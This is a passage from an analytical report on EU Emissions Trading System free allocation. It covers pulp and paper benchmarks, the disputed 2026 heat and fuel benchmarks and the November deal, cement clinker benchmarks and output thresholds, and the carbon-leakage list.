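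A gas-fired newsprint mill cannot match the top ten percent by saving energy. Those leading mills emitted an average of 0.018 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of paper in 2021-2022, which a gas boiler could match only by supplying less than 0.3 gigajoules of heat per tonne. After pressing, the sheet still holds roughly a tonne of water for each tonne of paper, and evaporating that water takes about 2.3 gigajoules. Even a mill emitting at the benchmark level could get only 2.4 gigajoules per tonne from a gas boiler.

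The European Commission publishes the emissions on each curve but not the fuels, so the role of biomass is partly inferred. Some newsprint mills also recover steam from the electric machines that grind wood into pulp. Emissions this low must come mostly from the source of the heat, because no mill can dry paper with almost no heat.

The table compares five products, in tonnes of CO2 or allowances per tonne of product. "Leaders" means the average of the top ten percent of installations, and the sector figure is weighted by output.

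| | Leaders, 2016-2017 | Sector, 2016-2017 | Free allocation in 2021 as a share of 2016-2017 emissions | Leaders, 2021-2022 | Benchmark, 2026-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsprint | 0.007 | 0.161 | 129% | 0.018 | 0.149 |
| Recovered paper pulp | 0.000 | 0.017 | 171% | 0.000 | 0.020 |
| Coated carton board | 0.011 | 0.143 | 143% | 0.034 | 0.137 |
| Uncoated fine paper | 0.011 | 0.179 | 127% | 0.015 | 0.159 |
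| Tissue | 0.139 | 0.352 | 70% | 0.170 | 0.167 |

Newsprint mills received 1.31 million allowances for 2021, while their emissions in 2016-2017 averaged 1.02 million tonnes. Makers of recovered paper pulp received 1.07 million allowances, compared with average emissions of 0.62 million tonnes. Half of the 256 plants on the recovered paper pulp curve emitted 0.002 tonnes or less per tonne of pulp, at most a fifteenth of their benchmark at the time.

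These surpluses have the same cause as those in nitric acid. Ten of the eleven pulp and paper benchmarks were cut by the maximum 50 percent, and they make up half of all product benchmarks cut by that much. The newsprint benchmark also started high. Its starting value of 0.298 came from technical literature and equals the emissions from a gas boiler supplying 4.8 gigajoules of steam. The new benchmark is slightly below the newsprint sector's 2016-2017 intensity, so the sector's overall surplus has probably gone, but the surplus for recovered paper pulp may remain.

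Tissue makers are in the same industry but got allowances for only 70 percent of their emissions. Tissue mills usually buy their pulp, so they have no bark or pulping residues to burn, and many dry the sheet with gas burners. The leading tissue mills emit about nine times as much per tonne as the leading newsprint mills. Some of that gap is due to differences between the products, but a good part is probably due to which mills have wood waste on site.

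### How a pulp line gets to zero

Some of the zeros come from the accounting for heat. Suppose a pulp line emits 5,000 tonnes of CO2 from gas and sends 200 terajoules of bark-fired steam to a neighbouring factory. The standard deduction for exported heat, 40.5 tonnes per terajoule in the second update, is 8,100 tonnes here, even though the steam caused none of the gas emissions. The result is minus 3,100 tonnes, and the European Commission sets negative results to zero.

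For long fibre kraft pulp, which mills cook from softwood, the leaders' average rose from 0.001 to 0.046 between the updates. One likely reason is the smaller deduction for exported heat in the second update. Another is a 2023 change to the Emissions Trading Directive that excludes a plant from the system if sustainable biomass causes more than 95 percent of its emissions over several years. This change probably removed some of the cleanest mills from the curve.

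Under the 95 percent threshold, a mill at 94 percent keeps free allowances it hardly needs, but it would lose them all if it replaced a little more of its oil or gas with biomass.

Carbon Market Watch considers the zero rating wrong, wants the EU to remove it from the Renewable Energy Directive, and warns against benchmarks skewed in favour of plants that burn biomass. The objection is strongest for trees felled for fuel, since a forest takes decades to reabsorb the carbon, and weaker for bark and pulping residues, which would rot or burn soon anyway. The ranking of installations depends heavily on the zero rating. If the system counted the CO2 from burning biomass, a wood boiler with 90 percent efficiency would be rated at 124 tonnes per terajoule of heat, compared with 105 for an equally efficient coal boiler. The bark-burning newsprint mill would drop from the top of its curve to near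 the bottom.

### One curve for dairies and tile kilns

The heat and fuel benchmarks cover whatever has no product benchmark, including most food processing, many chemicals and ceramic wall tiles. The heat benchmark applies when a factory heats its process with steam or hot water, which can be metered, and the fuel benchmark applies when a flame heats the product directly, as in a tile kiln. In 2016-2017, the heat curve had 6,350 sub-installations and the fuel curve had 2,657.

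The Commission based the first heat and fuel benchmarks on natural gas, and updated the later ones with the same formula as the product benchmarks. All figures are per terajoule.

| | Heat | Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 62.3 | 56.1 |
| Top-ten-percent average, 2016-2017 | 1.6 | 34.3 |
| Median, 2016-2017 | 60.9 | 56.1 |
| Benchmark, 2021-2025 | 47.3 | 42.6 |
| Top-ten-percent average, 2021-2022 | 7.2 | 10.4 |
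| Benchmark, 2026-2030 | 31.2 | 28.1 |

Both benchmarks fell by 34 percent from the previous period, to half their starting value, because the maximum annual reduction applied. Without a maximum, the formula would have put both below zero. The leaders' exact emissions therefore no longer affect the benchmarks. The fuel average dropped from 34.3 to 10.4, but the benchmark would have been 28.1 even if the average had not changed. Argus Media reported that the Commission had included emissions from electricity in both averages, but this did not change the benchmarks either. The EU's legislators in effect set both benchmarks in 2023, when they raised the maximum to 2.5 percent a year.

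Another weakness of the fuel benchmark is that it counts terajoules of fuel and doesn't measure how well a plant uses them. A gas kiln that fires twice as many tiles per terajoule still emits 56.1 tonnes per terajoule, so its position on the curve doesn't change. The heat benchmark does reward an efficient boiler, but not a factory that needs less steam.

A kiln operator that saves fuel also loses free allowances, because the activity level is the amount of fuel used. The table shows what the operator of a gas kiln gains by using one terajoule less gas a year, once the authorities have updated the activity level.

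| | Benchmark of 42.6 | Benchmark of 28.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowances saved | 56.1 | 56.1 |
| Free allowances lost if the kiln uses less fuel | 42.6 | 28.1 |
| Net gain from using less fuel | 13.5 (€1,080) | 28.0 (€2,240) |
| Net gain from switching to biogas | 56.1 (€4,488) | 56.1 (€4,488) |

An operator that switches to sustainable biogas keeps the whole saving, because its activity level doesn't change. Using less gas earns half as much as switching under the new benchmark, and earned less than a quarter as much under the old one.

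### What a tile maker can fairly complain about

Tile makers fire their product at more than 1,000°C. Ash from solid biomass would spoil the glaze, biogas and hydrogen are scarce and expensive, and large electric kilns are still rare. Tile makers therefore have few ways to reduce emissions per terajoule, the only thing the fuel benchmark measures. They can use less gas per tile, but the benchmark does not measure that. The plants with the lowest emissions per terajoule may be burning biomass to dry something at a few hundred degrees.

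The median on the fuel curve in 2016-2017 was 56.1 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule, the same as for natural gas. Free allowances used to cover 76 percent of a gas-fired kiln's fuel emissions and now cover 50 percent. The difference is 14.5 allowances per terajoule, so a factory that burns 1,000 terajoules a year pays another €1.16 million a year. CBAM does not cover ceramics, so tile importers face no matching charge. There may be no tile plant that meets the new benchmark.

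As a remedy, Spain's industry minister proposed separate reference levels for different temperature ranges in April 2026, according to López Hernández. Kilns would then have a different reference level from dairies, which can make their steam with electric boilers, heat pumps or wood chips. Electric heating has become more attractive to such plants because the heat and fuel benchmarks now also cover heat made from electricity. A dairy with an electric boiler gets 31.2 allowances per terajoule of heat and has no emissions of its own to cover.

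### The case for leaving the benchmarks alone

Carbon Market Watch supported the update because it followed rules set in advance, and praised the Commission for resisting calls to freeze the old values. Companies plan boilers and kilns many years ahead, which is easier when the schedule doesn't change. The group also points out that governments gave away nearly 500 million allowances in 2024, worth more than €32 billion at that year's average price, and could have spent the money on climate policy or on poorer households. Sandbag, another campaign group, considers more free allocation unnecessary and expects it to slow the EU's move away from fossil fuels, according to López Hernández.

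The new heat benchmark was also easy to foresee. When the directive set the maximum cut at 50 percent in May 2023, the Commission had already published a leaders' average of 1.6 for 2016-2017. The benchmark would have ended up above 31.2 only if the next average had exceeded 40.5. Companies had almost three years' notice of the figure they protested against in 2026. The fuel benchmark was less certain, because the last average had been 34.3 and anything above 36.5 would have avoided the maximum cut.

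A lower benchmark also doubles what a gas user gains from saving fuel, as the kiln example shows. Neither campaign group makes this argument, but it is strong because saving fuel is the one thing nearly every plant under these benchmarks can do.

The tile makers' complaint is still valid, but it is about which plants the Commission compares and doesn't justify a higher benchmark for the dairy. Carbon Market Watch was open to separate benchmarks for different sectors, since they could be stricter for industries that can easily electrify. It asked for a transparent process, evidence for each new benchmark and regular reviews.

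### From the draft to the November deal

The Commission showed preliminary values to national experts in November 2025, and companies began lobbying before the official draft appeared. In a letter in February 2026, energy-intensive industries asked the Commission to suspend further cuts. A second letter, in April, proposed keeping the heat and fuel benchmarks at their 2021-2025 level or applying only the minimum reduction of 0.3 percent a year. Under the ordinary formula, which applies the reduction to the starting value, the minimum rate would have raised the heat benchmark from 47.3 to 58.6.

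The public consultation ran from 11 May to 8 June and drew more than 400 replies. Companies sent over half and business associations 38 percent, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Most replies concerned the heat and fuel benchmarks and asked for separate values for each sector. Estonia, France, Germany and Spain jointly called for a targeted law that would apply retroactively from January 2026.

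Member states approved the new values on 15 June. *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions* (Makuch, 2026) describes the vote as a compromise in which the Commission promised to review its method and give industry more free allowances. The Commission wrote a version of this promise into the regulation's preamble, so when the EU published the new heat and fuel benchmarks on 29 June, it also committed to replacing them.

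The replacement, COM(2026) 619, followed 18 days later. The Commission proposed to lower the maximum reduction rate for heat and fuel far enough to use up the roughly 80 million allowances still available for free allocation. That is about what remained in the reserve after the Commission drew on it to avoid a correction factor. If output stays at the level used for the 2021 allocation, the maximum would fall to roughly 1.9 percent a year and the heat benchmark would rise to the high thirties. Plants would receive the extra allowances for 2026 together with those for 2027.

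The Commission's impact assessment had also examined separate benchmarks for each sector, with the old maximum cut. The Commission dropped this option because only a few sectors would have gained. One would expect this if the tile makers' problem is real but uncommon, because an industry whose own leaders burn gas would get a higher benchmark, while one whose leaders burn biomass would stay at the maximum cut. The general increase that the Commission chose also gave more to plants that had never had the problem. For example, a dairy that burns wood chips would receive about seven more allowances per terajoule, all of which it could sell.

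Oil and gas extraction, refining and pipelines were to keep the stricter maximum, to "further incentivise decarbonisation". If the stricter benchmark has that effect on a refinery, it should have the same effect on a dairy, so the exclusion looks more like a judgement about which industries deserve help.

Parliament adopted its position on 22 October by 474 votes to 82, with 28 abstentions. Votemap's *Free emission allowances for industry 2026–2030* shows the Greens and the Left almost alone in opposition. Their motion to reject the proposal failed by 94 votes to 482. Parliament also added an option that the Commission had dropped, which allows a separate fuel benchmark for any sector whose performance differs significantly and demonstrably from the EU-wide value.

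Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on 12 November. It provides about 121 million allowances, as set out in The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026):

| Source or purpose | Allowances |
|---|---|
| Available under existing rules | 88 million |
| Withheld from plants that had not met conditions on energy efficiency or climate plans | 28 million |
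| Set aside for "highly exposed" sectors | 5 million |

The first figure is somewhat higher than the 80 million in the July proposal. The second means that industry as a whole gets back what individual plants forfeited. Plants that missed their conditions are still penalised, but the public no longer gains from the penalty.

EUbusiness' *EU institutions agree new rules for free carbon allowances* (2026) values the package at more than €10 billion and expects ceramics to benefit most from the separate fuel benchmarks. Graziano Verdi, president of the European ceramics federation, said the EU could not set a benchmark for tile makers before 2028 but would make up for 2026 and 2027, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ets* reported.

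Both institutions still have to endorse the text and adopt it formally after lawyers and linguists check it. No report of formal adoption had appeared by early December 2026, so 31.2 and 28.1 remain the legal values.

### Who had a reason to object

At 2021 output, sectors on the carbon-leakage list would lose about 158 million free allowances over five years under the 34 percent cut. The July proposal would have restored roughly half, and the November deal restores about three-quarters. The companies got most of what they wanted within five months of the member states' vote, although the data and the ranking had not changed.

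One reason is that the increase costs no plant anything. Every plant under a fallback benchmark receives the same addition per terajoule, including the leaders, which can sell it. So a company that had invested early in clean heat had no financial reason to defend the stricter value, at least for its own allocation. Steel and cement companies would have had a reason to defend it if the increase had triggered a correction factor and reduced their share. The Commission designed the proposal to avoid this, citing the "negative redistribution effects" on plants with product benchmarks. The cost falls mostly on governments, which could otherwise have auctioned many of these allowances, and on the people who would have benefited from the revenue.

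The dispute also came when the ranking no longer determined the benchmark. A company that wants a higher benchmark has to challenge the data or the choice of plants if the benchmark is based on measured emissions, but it can simply ask for a different legal limit if the leaders are so far ahead that the limit applies instead. The same could happen with the 20 product benchmarks that are at the maximum cut.

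It is too early to tell whether the reversal will discourage investment. It does not directly affect fuel switching, because a plant that switches still saves the full price of each allowance it no longer needs. But it reduces the gain from saving fuel, and companies have learned that a benchmark can rise again after they protest. A company that had planned to replace its gas boilers before the next update may now think it cheaper to lobby first.

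The separate fuel benchmark for ceramics is easier to defend than the general increase, since it would compare kilns with kilns. It could still do harm if the Commission keeps measuring emissions per terajoule. If the leading kilns all burn natural gas, the formula would apply only the minimum cut and give a benchmark of 52.7 allowances per terajoule. A tile maker that avoided burning a terajoule of gas would then save 56.1 allowances but lose 52.7 in free allocation, leaving it with 3.4, worth €272. With a product benchmark per tonne of tiles, like the existing one for roof tiles, the same kilns would be compared and the operator would keep nearly all of the saving.

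The deal does not raise the cap on total emissions. The July proposal already aimed to use up the allowances available for free allocation, so any further increase before 2031 would probably have to come out of other industries' free allocation or the allowances that governments auction.

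## Cement: output thresholds and the choice to reward clinker

Cement makers lose free allowances by producing less clinker, because their benchmark is based on the clinker they produce, not the cement they sell. Similarly, a kiln operator under the fuel benchmark loses free allowances by burning less gas.

### Why less clinker means less CO2

Cement works make clinker by heating limestone and clay to around 1,500°C, according to the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI). S&P Global attributes over 60 percent of the industry's CO2 to process emissions, which come mainly from the limestone. Neither a better kiln nor a cleaner fuel removes these emissions.

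The works then grind the clinker with a little gypsum to make cement. They can replace part of the clinker with other minerals, such as slag from blast furnaces, fly ash from coal-fired power stations, ground limestone or calcined (heated) clay. Each tonne of clinker they replace avoids the emissions from both the fuel and the limestone used to make it. The substitution usually costs little. *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) describes slag and fly ash as less costly than the clinker they replace.

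Replacing clinker has limits because blended cements often harden more slowly, product standards restrict the recipes, and slag and fly ash will become scarcer as blast furnaces and coal plants close. Some estimates of the emissions savings also look optimistic. Global Cement's *Alliance for Low-Carbon Cement & Concrete launches* reported that twelve companies that sell or develop low-carbon products said lowering the clinker share to between 40 and 60 percent by 2050 would cut emissions by over half. Starting from about 75 percent, the industry would use 20 to 47 percent less clinker, so part of that cut would have to come from something else.

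### Tonnes of clinker or tonnes of cement

A hypothetical company sells 1 million tonnes of cement a year and emits 0.70 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker. It lowers the clinker share of its cement from 75 to 65 percent by adding ground limestone. The table compares the 2026-2030 clinker benchmark of 0.656 with an imaginary benchmark of 0.492 per tonne of cement, which gives the company the same allocation before the change. The table assumes the activity level follows output and leaves out the multiplier that reduces free allocation for cement.

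| | 75% clinker | 65% clinker | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions (tonnes of CO2) | 525,000 | 455,000 | −70,000 |
| Free allowances, benchmark per tonne of clinker | 492,000 | 426,400 | −65,600 |
| Free allowances, benchmark per tonne of cement | 492,000 | 492,000 | 0 |

At €80 per allowance, the company avoids emissions worth €5.6 million. It would keep all of that under a cement benchmark, but keeps €352,000 under the clinker benchmark because it gets no allowances for clinker it doesn't make.

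The best argument for the clinker benchmark is that it discourages companies from replacing their own clinker with imports. Clinker stores well and can be shipped. Under a cement benchmark, the company could close its kiln, import clinker and still receive 492,000 free allowances for grinding it. It would save €56 in carbon costs on every tonne of clinker, while shipping a tonne from Alexandria to Rotterdam cost roughly €20, according to a 2008 estimate that Branger and colleagues cite. The emissions would move to Egypt, which is carbon leakage. Under the clinker benchmark, closing the kiln would save only €3.50 per tonne, because the company would also lose its free allowances.

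A cement benchmark also faces a practical objection. Global Cement's *CEMBUREAU raises concerns over FAR's alternative hydraulic binder definition* (2024) reported a point made by Cembureau, the European cement association, that companies often make cement at sites outside the trading system. Grinding takes electricity but little fuel, so a stand-alone grinding plant may have no emissions to report. The benchmark would have to either include these plants or put them at a disadvantage against competitors that grind next to their kilns. As with scrap in steelmaking, some of the reward for using slag would also probably go to slag owners through higher prices.

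The argument against a clinker benchmark is that builders buy cement, and cement with less clinker can often do the same job. Carbon Market Watch (2026) cites the clinker benchmark as a failure to apply "one product, one benchmark" and says that it benefits incumbents and outdated processes. The EU does set a limit per tonne of cement in its taxonomy, a list of investments that count as green. The taxonomy's limits are 0.722 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker and 0.469 per tonne of grey cement, according to EU Taxonomy App's *Manufacture of Cement*. The cement limit is 65 percent of the clinker limit, so it corresponds to a leading kiln and a clinker share of 65 percent.

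California found a way to avoid most of the dilemma. Its carbon market counts a cement maker's output as:

counted output = clinker produced × (1 + *a* / *r*)

Here *r* is the clinker share of the cement and *a* is the share of limestone and gypsum. If the company in the example starts with 10 percent limestone and gypsum, its counted output is 850,000 tonnes. Replacing 100,000 tonnes of clinker with limestone leaves that figure unchanged. If the company closes its kiln and imports clinker, its counted output falls to zero. The formula does not reward slag or fly ash, but it gives cement makers a reason to use less clinker without paying them to import it. The EU could have used this approach in 2011.

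CBAM also weakens the trade argument, since imported clinker will increasingly face a carbon charge too. But the same law phases out free allocation for cement, so if the EU corrected the benchmark's unit, the change would soon have no effect.

### The Phase 3 thresholds

In Phase 3, a plant's activity level was normally fixed at its median output in 2005-2008 or in 2009-2010, whichever was higher. For many cement plants, the higher figure came from the building boom. A company could therefore use less clinker and keep its free allowances, at least until the next period. It could also keep them if it made less clinker because construction had fallen.

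To limit such windfalls, the EU reduced the allocation of plants whose output fell very far:

| Output as a share of the past level | Share of the allocation the plant keeps |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | 100% |
| 25% to below 50% | 50% |
| 10% to below 25% | 25% |
| Below 10% | 0% |

Branger and colleagues illustrate the flaw with a plant that used to make 1 million tonnes of clinker a year and can now sell only 400,000. At that level it loses half its allocation, or about 361,000 allowances. If it makes another 100,000 tonnes, it reaches the 50 percent threshold and gets them back. At the 2012 allowance price of €8, the recovered allowances are worth €2.9 million and the extra emissions cost €0.64 million. The plant gains if it can dispose of the extra clinker at a loss of less than about €22 per tonne. At an allowance price of €80, that limit would be over €220, far more than clinker costs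 to make, so the plant could throw the extra clinker away and still gain.

### What cement plants did in 2012

Output in 2012 was the first to count, because it determined free allocation for 2013. Cement consumption in the EU fell by 13 percent that year, and in several countries it was already half its 2007 level or less. Many plants were therefore close to or below a threshold.

Branger and colleagues studied 246 clinker plants. Plants publish their emissions but not their output, so the researchers estimated output from emissions, which is possible because clinker is uniform enough. They checked their estimates against the 2013 allocations, which show whether a plant had missed a threshold. They then modelled what each plant would have produced without the thresholds, using earlier data on national cement consumption and economic output and on each plant's size, carbon intensity and distance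 from the coast. They ran the model 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty.

They divided the countries into two groups. In the low-demand group, which included Spain, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Ireland, cement consumption in 2011-2012 averaged less than 70 percent of its 2007 level.

| | Extra clinker in 2012 (million tonnes) | 95% range | Change from modelled output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-demand countries | +7.2 | 5.0 to 9.2 | +15% |
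| of which Spain | +3.5 | 2.5 to 4.4 | +28% |
| of which Greece | +2.0 | 1.3 to 2.6 | +56% |
| Other countries | −0.8 | −4.2 to 2.5 | −1% |
| All countries | +6.4 | 2.3 to 10.2 | +5% |

The extra clinker caused an estimated 5.8 million tonnes of CO2 (range 2.2 to 9.1 million). In the low-demand countries, 50 plants should have lost part of their allocation, but only 20 did.

Some companies moved production between their own plants. A company in Portugal ran its three plants at 34, 55 and 71 percent of their past level in 2011, then at 64, 51 and 60 percent in 2012, all above the threshold. Such shifts add transport but no clinker. Surplus clinker had to go elsewhere, and net clinker exports from the low-demand countries rose from 1.9 to 6.2 million tonnes, mostly to Africa and Latin America. The model predicts 4.6 million tonnes without the thresholds, so the researchers attribute only 1.6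 million tonnes of clinker exports to the rule, plus 1.7 million tonnes exported as cement.

They attribute the remaining 3.9 million tonnes to cement with more clinker in it. In one year, the clinker share rose from 76 to 82 percent in Spain and from 71 to 75 percent in Greece. The rule therefore seems to have reversed one of the cheapest ways of cutting emissions in the countries where it mattered most. However, the 3.9 million tonnes is only what was left over, and some of it may have been in storage.

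The thresholds saved some allowances. Cement plants received 138.1 million, compared with 144.5 million without the thresholds. They would have received 123.2 million without the strategic production, and 98.2 million if allocation had followed output exactly.

The totals depend heavily on the model. The thresholds applied to every plant at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison, and the study covers a single year during a deep recession. If the model overstated how much Spanish output would have fallen, it also overstated the extra clinker. The researchers also assumed that the allocation rules did not affect cement prices or sales, because executives said in interviews that they had not passed on carbon costs, partly for fear of losing free allowances later. That assumption might not hold at a higher carbon price.

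The evidence that plants responded is much stronger than the estimate of how much they responded. In the low-demand countries, plants bunched just above 25 and 50 percent in 2012. A misjudged recession would shift the whole distribution rather than produce peaks at the levels the law rewarded. The executives also confirmed the practice.

The effect on the climate may have been smaller than 5.8 million tonnes, because exported clinker probably replaced some production elsewhere. The cap also still limited total emissions in the EU, although it was hardly a constraint in 2012 because there were so many spare allowances.

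### The Phase 4 repair

Branger and colleagues warned that adding more thresholds could draw more plants into the same behaviour, and preferred an allocation that followed output continuously. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1842* (2019) came close to this approach. Once a plant's two-year average output differs from the past level by more than 15 percent, authorities change its allocation by the exact percentage difference. They then adjust it again only when the difference moves into another 5-point interval, such as 20 to 25 percent. If output returns to within 15 percent of the past level, the plant gets its original allocation back.

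This removes the large jump at 50 percent. A plant that raises production from 40 to 50 percent of a past level of 1 million tonnes now gains 69,300 allowances at the 2021-2025 benchmark. If it emits 0.8 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker, it needs 80,000 more allowances, so the gain no longer covers the emissions from the extra production.

A smaller jump in allowances remains where output is 15 percent below its past level. At the 2026-2030 benchmark, a plant whose average output is 84 percent of its past level gets about 551,000 allowances, and at 85 percent it gets 656,000. By making 10,000 tonnes more a year, it gains 105,000 allowances and uses 8,000 of them, which leaves a surplus worth €7.8 million at €80 per allowance. In 2012, moving from 49 to 50 percent brought a larger jump in allowances but was worth only €2.8 million, because the price was a tenth as high. The multiplier for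 cement reduces the current gain each year, to around €3.7 million in 2030. Averaging output over two years also makes it harder to reach the threshold by accident or with a burst of production in December. The emissions records that revealed the bunching in 2012 could show whether plants now gather just above 85 percent.

Outside the 15 percent band, the revised rules gave plants a steadier incentive to produce. Each additional tonne of clinker now earns 0.656 free allowances, so a plant that emits 0.8 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker pays for only 0.144 tonnes, or €12 instead of €64. This helps the plant compete with imports, but it also makes exports and clinker-rich cement more attractive than they would be at the full carbon price and gives builders less reason to use cement sparingly.

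The new rule can be worse than the old one for a company that wants to use less clinker. The company that went from 75 to 65 percent clinker cut its clinker output by 13 percent, which is within the band, so it keeps all its free allowances until the next allocation period and gains the full 70,000. If it goes to 60 percent instead, its clinker output falls by 20 percent and it loses 98,400 free allowances. Its emissions fall by 105,000 tonnes, but it gains only 6,600 allowances, less than a tenth of what it gains by stopping at 65 percent. Under the Phase 3 rules, it would have kept the full 105,000.

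The Commission recognised this problem for other industries. A factory under the heat or fuel benchmark keeps its allocation if it can show that its energy use fell by more than 15 percent because it became more efficient. Cement makers have no such exemption for using clinker more efficiently.

From 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/772* raises the minimum adjustment from 100 to 300 allowances and ends free allocation on the day a plant closes. Under the 2019 rules, a closed plant kept its allowances until the end of the year.

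### Alternative binders

In 2024, the European Commission redefined the product covered by the grey clinker benchmark as "grey cement clinker or alternative hydraulic binders", counted together. A hydraulic binder is a material that hardens when mixed with water. The new definition has applied to existing plants since January 2026.

The European Commission's *Guidance Document n°9 on the harmonised free allocation methodology* (2024) sets three tests for a binder. It must be suitable for making cement, must not fall under another product benchmark, and must not be a by-product or waste, which rules out slag and fly ash. Calcined clay is one example that passes. Making it requires much lower temperatures than making clinker, and the clay, unlike limestone, releases almost no CO2 when heated.

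The table shows what happens if the company replaces 200,000 tonnes of clinker a year, enough to take it outside the 15 percent band. It assumes that making calcined clay emits 0.2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne.

| | Ground limestone or slag | Calcined clay |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions avoided (tonnes of CO2) | 140,000 | 100,000 |
| Free allowances lost | 131,200 | 0 |
| Net gain in allowances | 8,800 | 100,000 |
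| Value at €80 | €0.7 million | €8.0 million |

Calcined clay now gets the full reward that a cement benchmark would have given it. Limestone and slag still get almost none, although they avoid more emissions. Leaving out slag is reasonable, because steelworks produce the same amount with or without free allowances. The much lower reward for limestone than for clay is harder to justify, and California's formula shows that a regulator can include limestone.

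Cembureau objected to the change from the start. It argued that calcined clay is not a hydraulic binder, because it hardens only with lime or clinker, and wanted to limit the definition to materials in the main European cement standard. The association has a point about the chemistry, but the clay replaces clinker in cement, which matters more for emissions, and the Commission kept calcined clay in the final guidance. The association, now called Cement Europe, still complains of a "new, unclear binder concept" on its page *EU ETS*. In World Cement's *Cement Europe supports calls for investment security through ETS and CBAM*, it called the uncertainty unhelpful for long-term planning. Its members own the kilns, so they also stand to lose if the benchmark falls.

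Binders have probably not caused the fall in the clinker benchmark so far. When pellet plants joined the iron ore benchmark, the average for the leading plants dropped by 85 percent. The clinker average was only about 0.009 tonnes below its earlier trend. With 19 plants in the leading group, a single clay plant emitting 0.2 tonnes would have lowered the average by about 0.026 tonnes. The data come from 2021-2022, before the definition changed.

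It is too early to tell whether the change has led anyone to build a clay plant or use less clinker. Operators will not report their emissions for 2026, the first year under the new definition, until 2027. Low-clinker projects were already under way for other reasons. S&P Global reported in December 2025 that Ecocem, an Irish company, is building a €50 million production line in Dunkirk for a cement that it says can cut emissions by up to 70 percent. The new definition is unlikely to explain that investment, because Ecocem's business relies on slag, which the benchmark excludes.

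Two obstacles may keep the effect small. The EEB (2026), a federation of environmental groups, reports that many low-carbon binders cannot enter the single market because producers cannot get them certified as cement, and free allowances do not help a company that cannot sell its product. The reward is also temporary, although a plant should run for decades. According to López Hernández, the multiplier for cement falls from 97.5 percent in 2026 to 51.5 percent in 2030 and 14 percent in 2033. A tonne of calcined clay therefore earns surplus allowances worth about €35 in 2026 but only €11 in 2030. Linklaters' *EU ETS* (2026) explains that in July 2026 the Commission proposed a slower phase-out lasting until 2038. That would prolong both the reward for clay and the penalty for replacing clinker with limestone.

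## The carbon-leakage list and the conditions on free allowances

Whether a sector is on the carbon-leakage list can affect a plant's free allocation more than the plant's own emissions do. Listed sectors receive 100 percent of the benchmark amount. In Phase 3, unlisted sectors received 80 percent in 2013, and their share fell in equal steps to 30 percent in 2020. The share stays at 30 percent until 2026 and then falls to zero by 2030, according to López Hernández.

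Being on the carbon-leakage list gave a clinker plant an extra 0.485 free allowances per tonne of clinker in 2021-2025, worth €39 at €80 per allowance. In the example of the two cement plants, emitting 0.15 tonnes less per tonne of clinker was worth €12.

Listed and unlisted sectors share the heat benchmark, which leads to some odd comparisons. Concentrated tomato purée is on the list, but vegetable processing as a whole is not. Suppose a purée factory makes steam in a coal boiler and a factory that preserves peas uses a gas boiler, and both boilers are 90 percent efficient. The table shows the result per terajoule of heat at the 2021-2025 benchmark.

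| | Purée, coal boiler | Peas, gas boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions (tonnes of CO2) | 105 | 62.3 |
| Free allowances | 47.3 | 14.2 |
| Allowances to buy | 57.7 | 48.1 |

The coal boiler emits about 43 tonnes more, but its owner buys only about 10 more allowances. Public support therefore depends heavily on how well the list identifies the companies that might leave. The list doesn't help the purée maker against a rival that uses gas, because both have the same leakage factor.

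### How a sector gets on the list

The European Commission assesses whole sectors first and can then add individual products. The Phase 3 and Phase 4 tests both use trade intensity, which is a sector's imports plus exports outside the system, divided by its turnover plus imports.

The Phase 3 test also used the sector's carbon cost, including higher electricity bills, at an assumed €30 per allowance. The Commission compared this cost with gross value added, which is roughly the sector's wages and profits. A sector qualified in any of these cases:

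- The carbon cost was at least 5 percent of gross value added, and trade intensity was above 10 percent.
- The carbon cost was at least 30 percent.
- Trade intensity was above 30 percent.

For Phase 4, the Commission multiplies a sector's trade intensity by its emissions intensity, measured in kilograms of CO2 per euro of gross value added. A sector qualifies for the carbon-leakage list if the result is above 0.2. If the result is between 0.15 and 0.2, the sector can ask for a closer assessment of its markets and profits.

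The table applies both tests to an invented machinery sector, with an invented cement sector for comparison.

| | Machinery | Cement |
|---|---|---|
| Gross value added | €3 billion | €5 billion |
| Emissions, including electricity (tonnes of CO2) | 0.6 million | 75 million |
| Trade intensity | 42% | 8% |
| Carbon cost at €30, as a share of gross value added | 0.6% | 45% |
| Phase 3 result | Listed, because of trade | Listed, because of cost |
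| Emissions per euro of gross value added | 0.2 kg | 15 kg |
| Multiplied by trade intensity | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| Phase 4 result | Not listed | Listed |

(The official Phase 3 calculation left out some allowances that a sector would have received free anyway, so its cost percentages were somewhat lower.)

Machinery makers were on the Phase 3 list although carbon would have cost them less than 1 percent of their value added. In Phase 4, a sector can no longer qualify on trade intensity alone. A sector with a trade intensity of 30 percent now needs emissions of at least 0.67 kilograms per euro of value added.

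For sectors with high emissions, the new test is hardly stricter. At €30 per allowance, a carbon cost of 5 percent corresponds to about 1.7 kilograms per euro. Multiplying this by the old trade threshold of 10 percent gives 0.17, which is close to the new threshold.

The list therefore shrank from well over 150 sectors and products to 63, but its share of industrial emissions fell only from about 97 to about 94 percent. The unlisted sectors include lignite mining, natural gas extraction and the casting of light metals. Because the sectors that pass the test produce about 94 percent of industrial emissions, the test does little to direct allowances to the companies most likely to move.

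### Which companies said they would move

For *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk*, Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2014) telephoned managers at 761 manufacturing firms in six European countries and asked whether carbon pricing would make them move production abroad or close the site. The interviewers scored each answer from 1 to 5 without telling the managers. A score of 1 meant no effect, 3 meant a loss of about a tenth of production, and 5 meant complete closure. The interviewers also asked how the answer would change if the firm received free allowances for 80 percent of its emissions.

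The average score was below 2, so most managers expected to move little or nothing. The second question made it possible to estimate how much difference free allowances would make to each firm.

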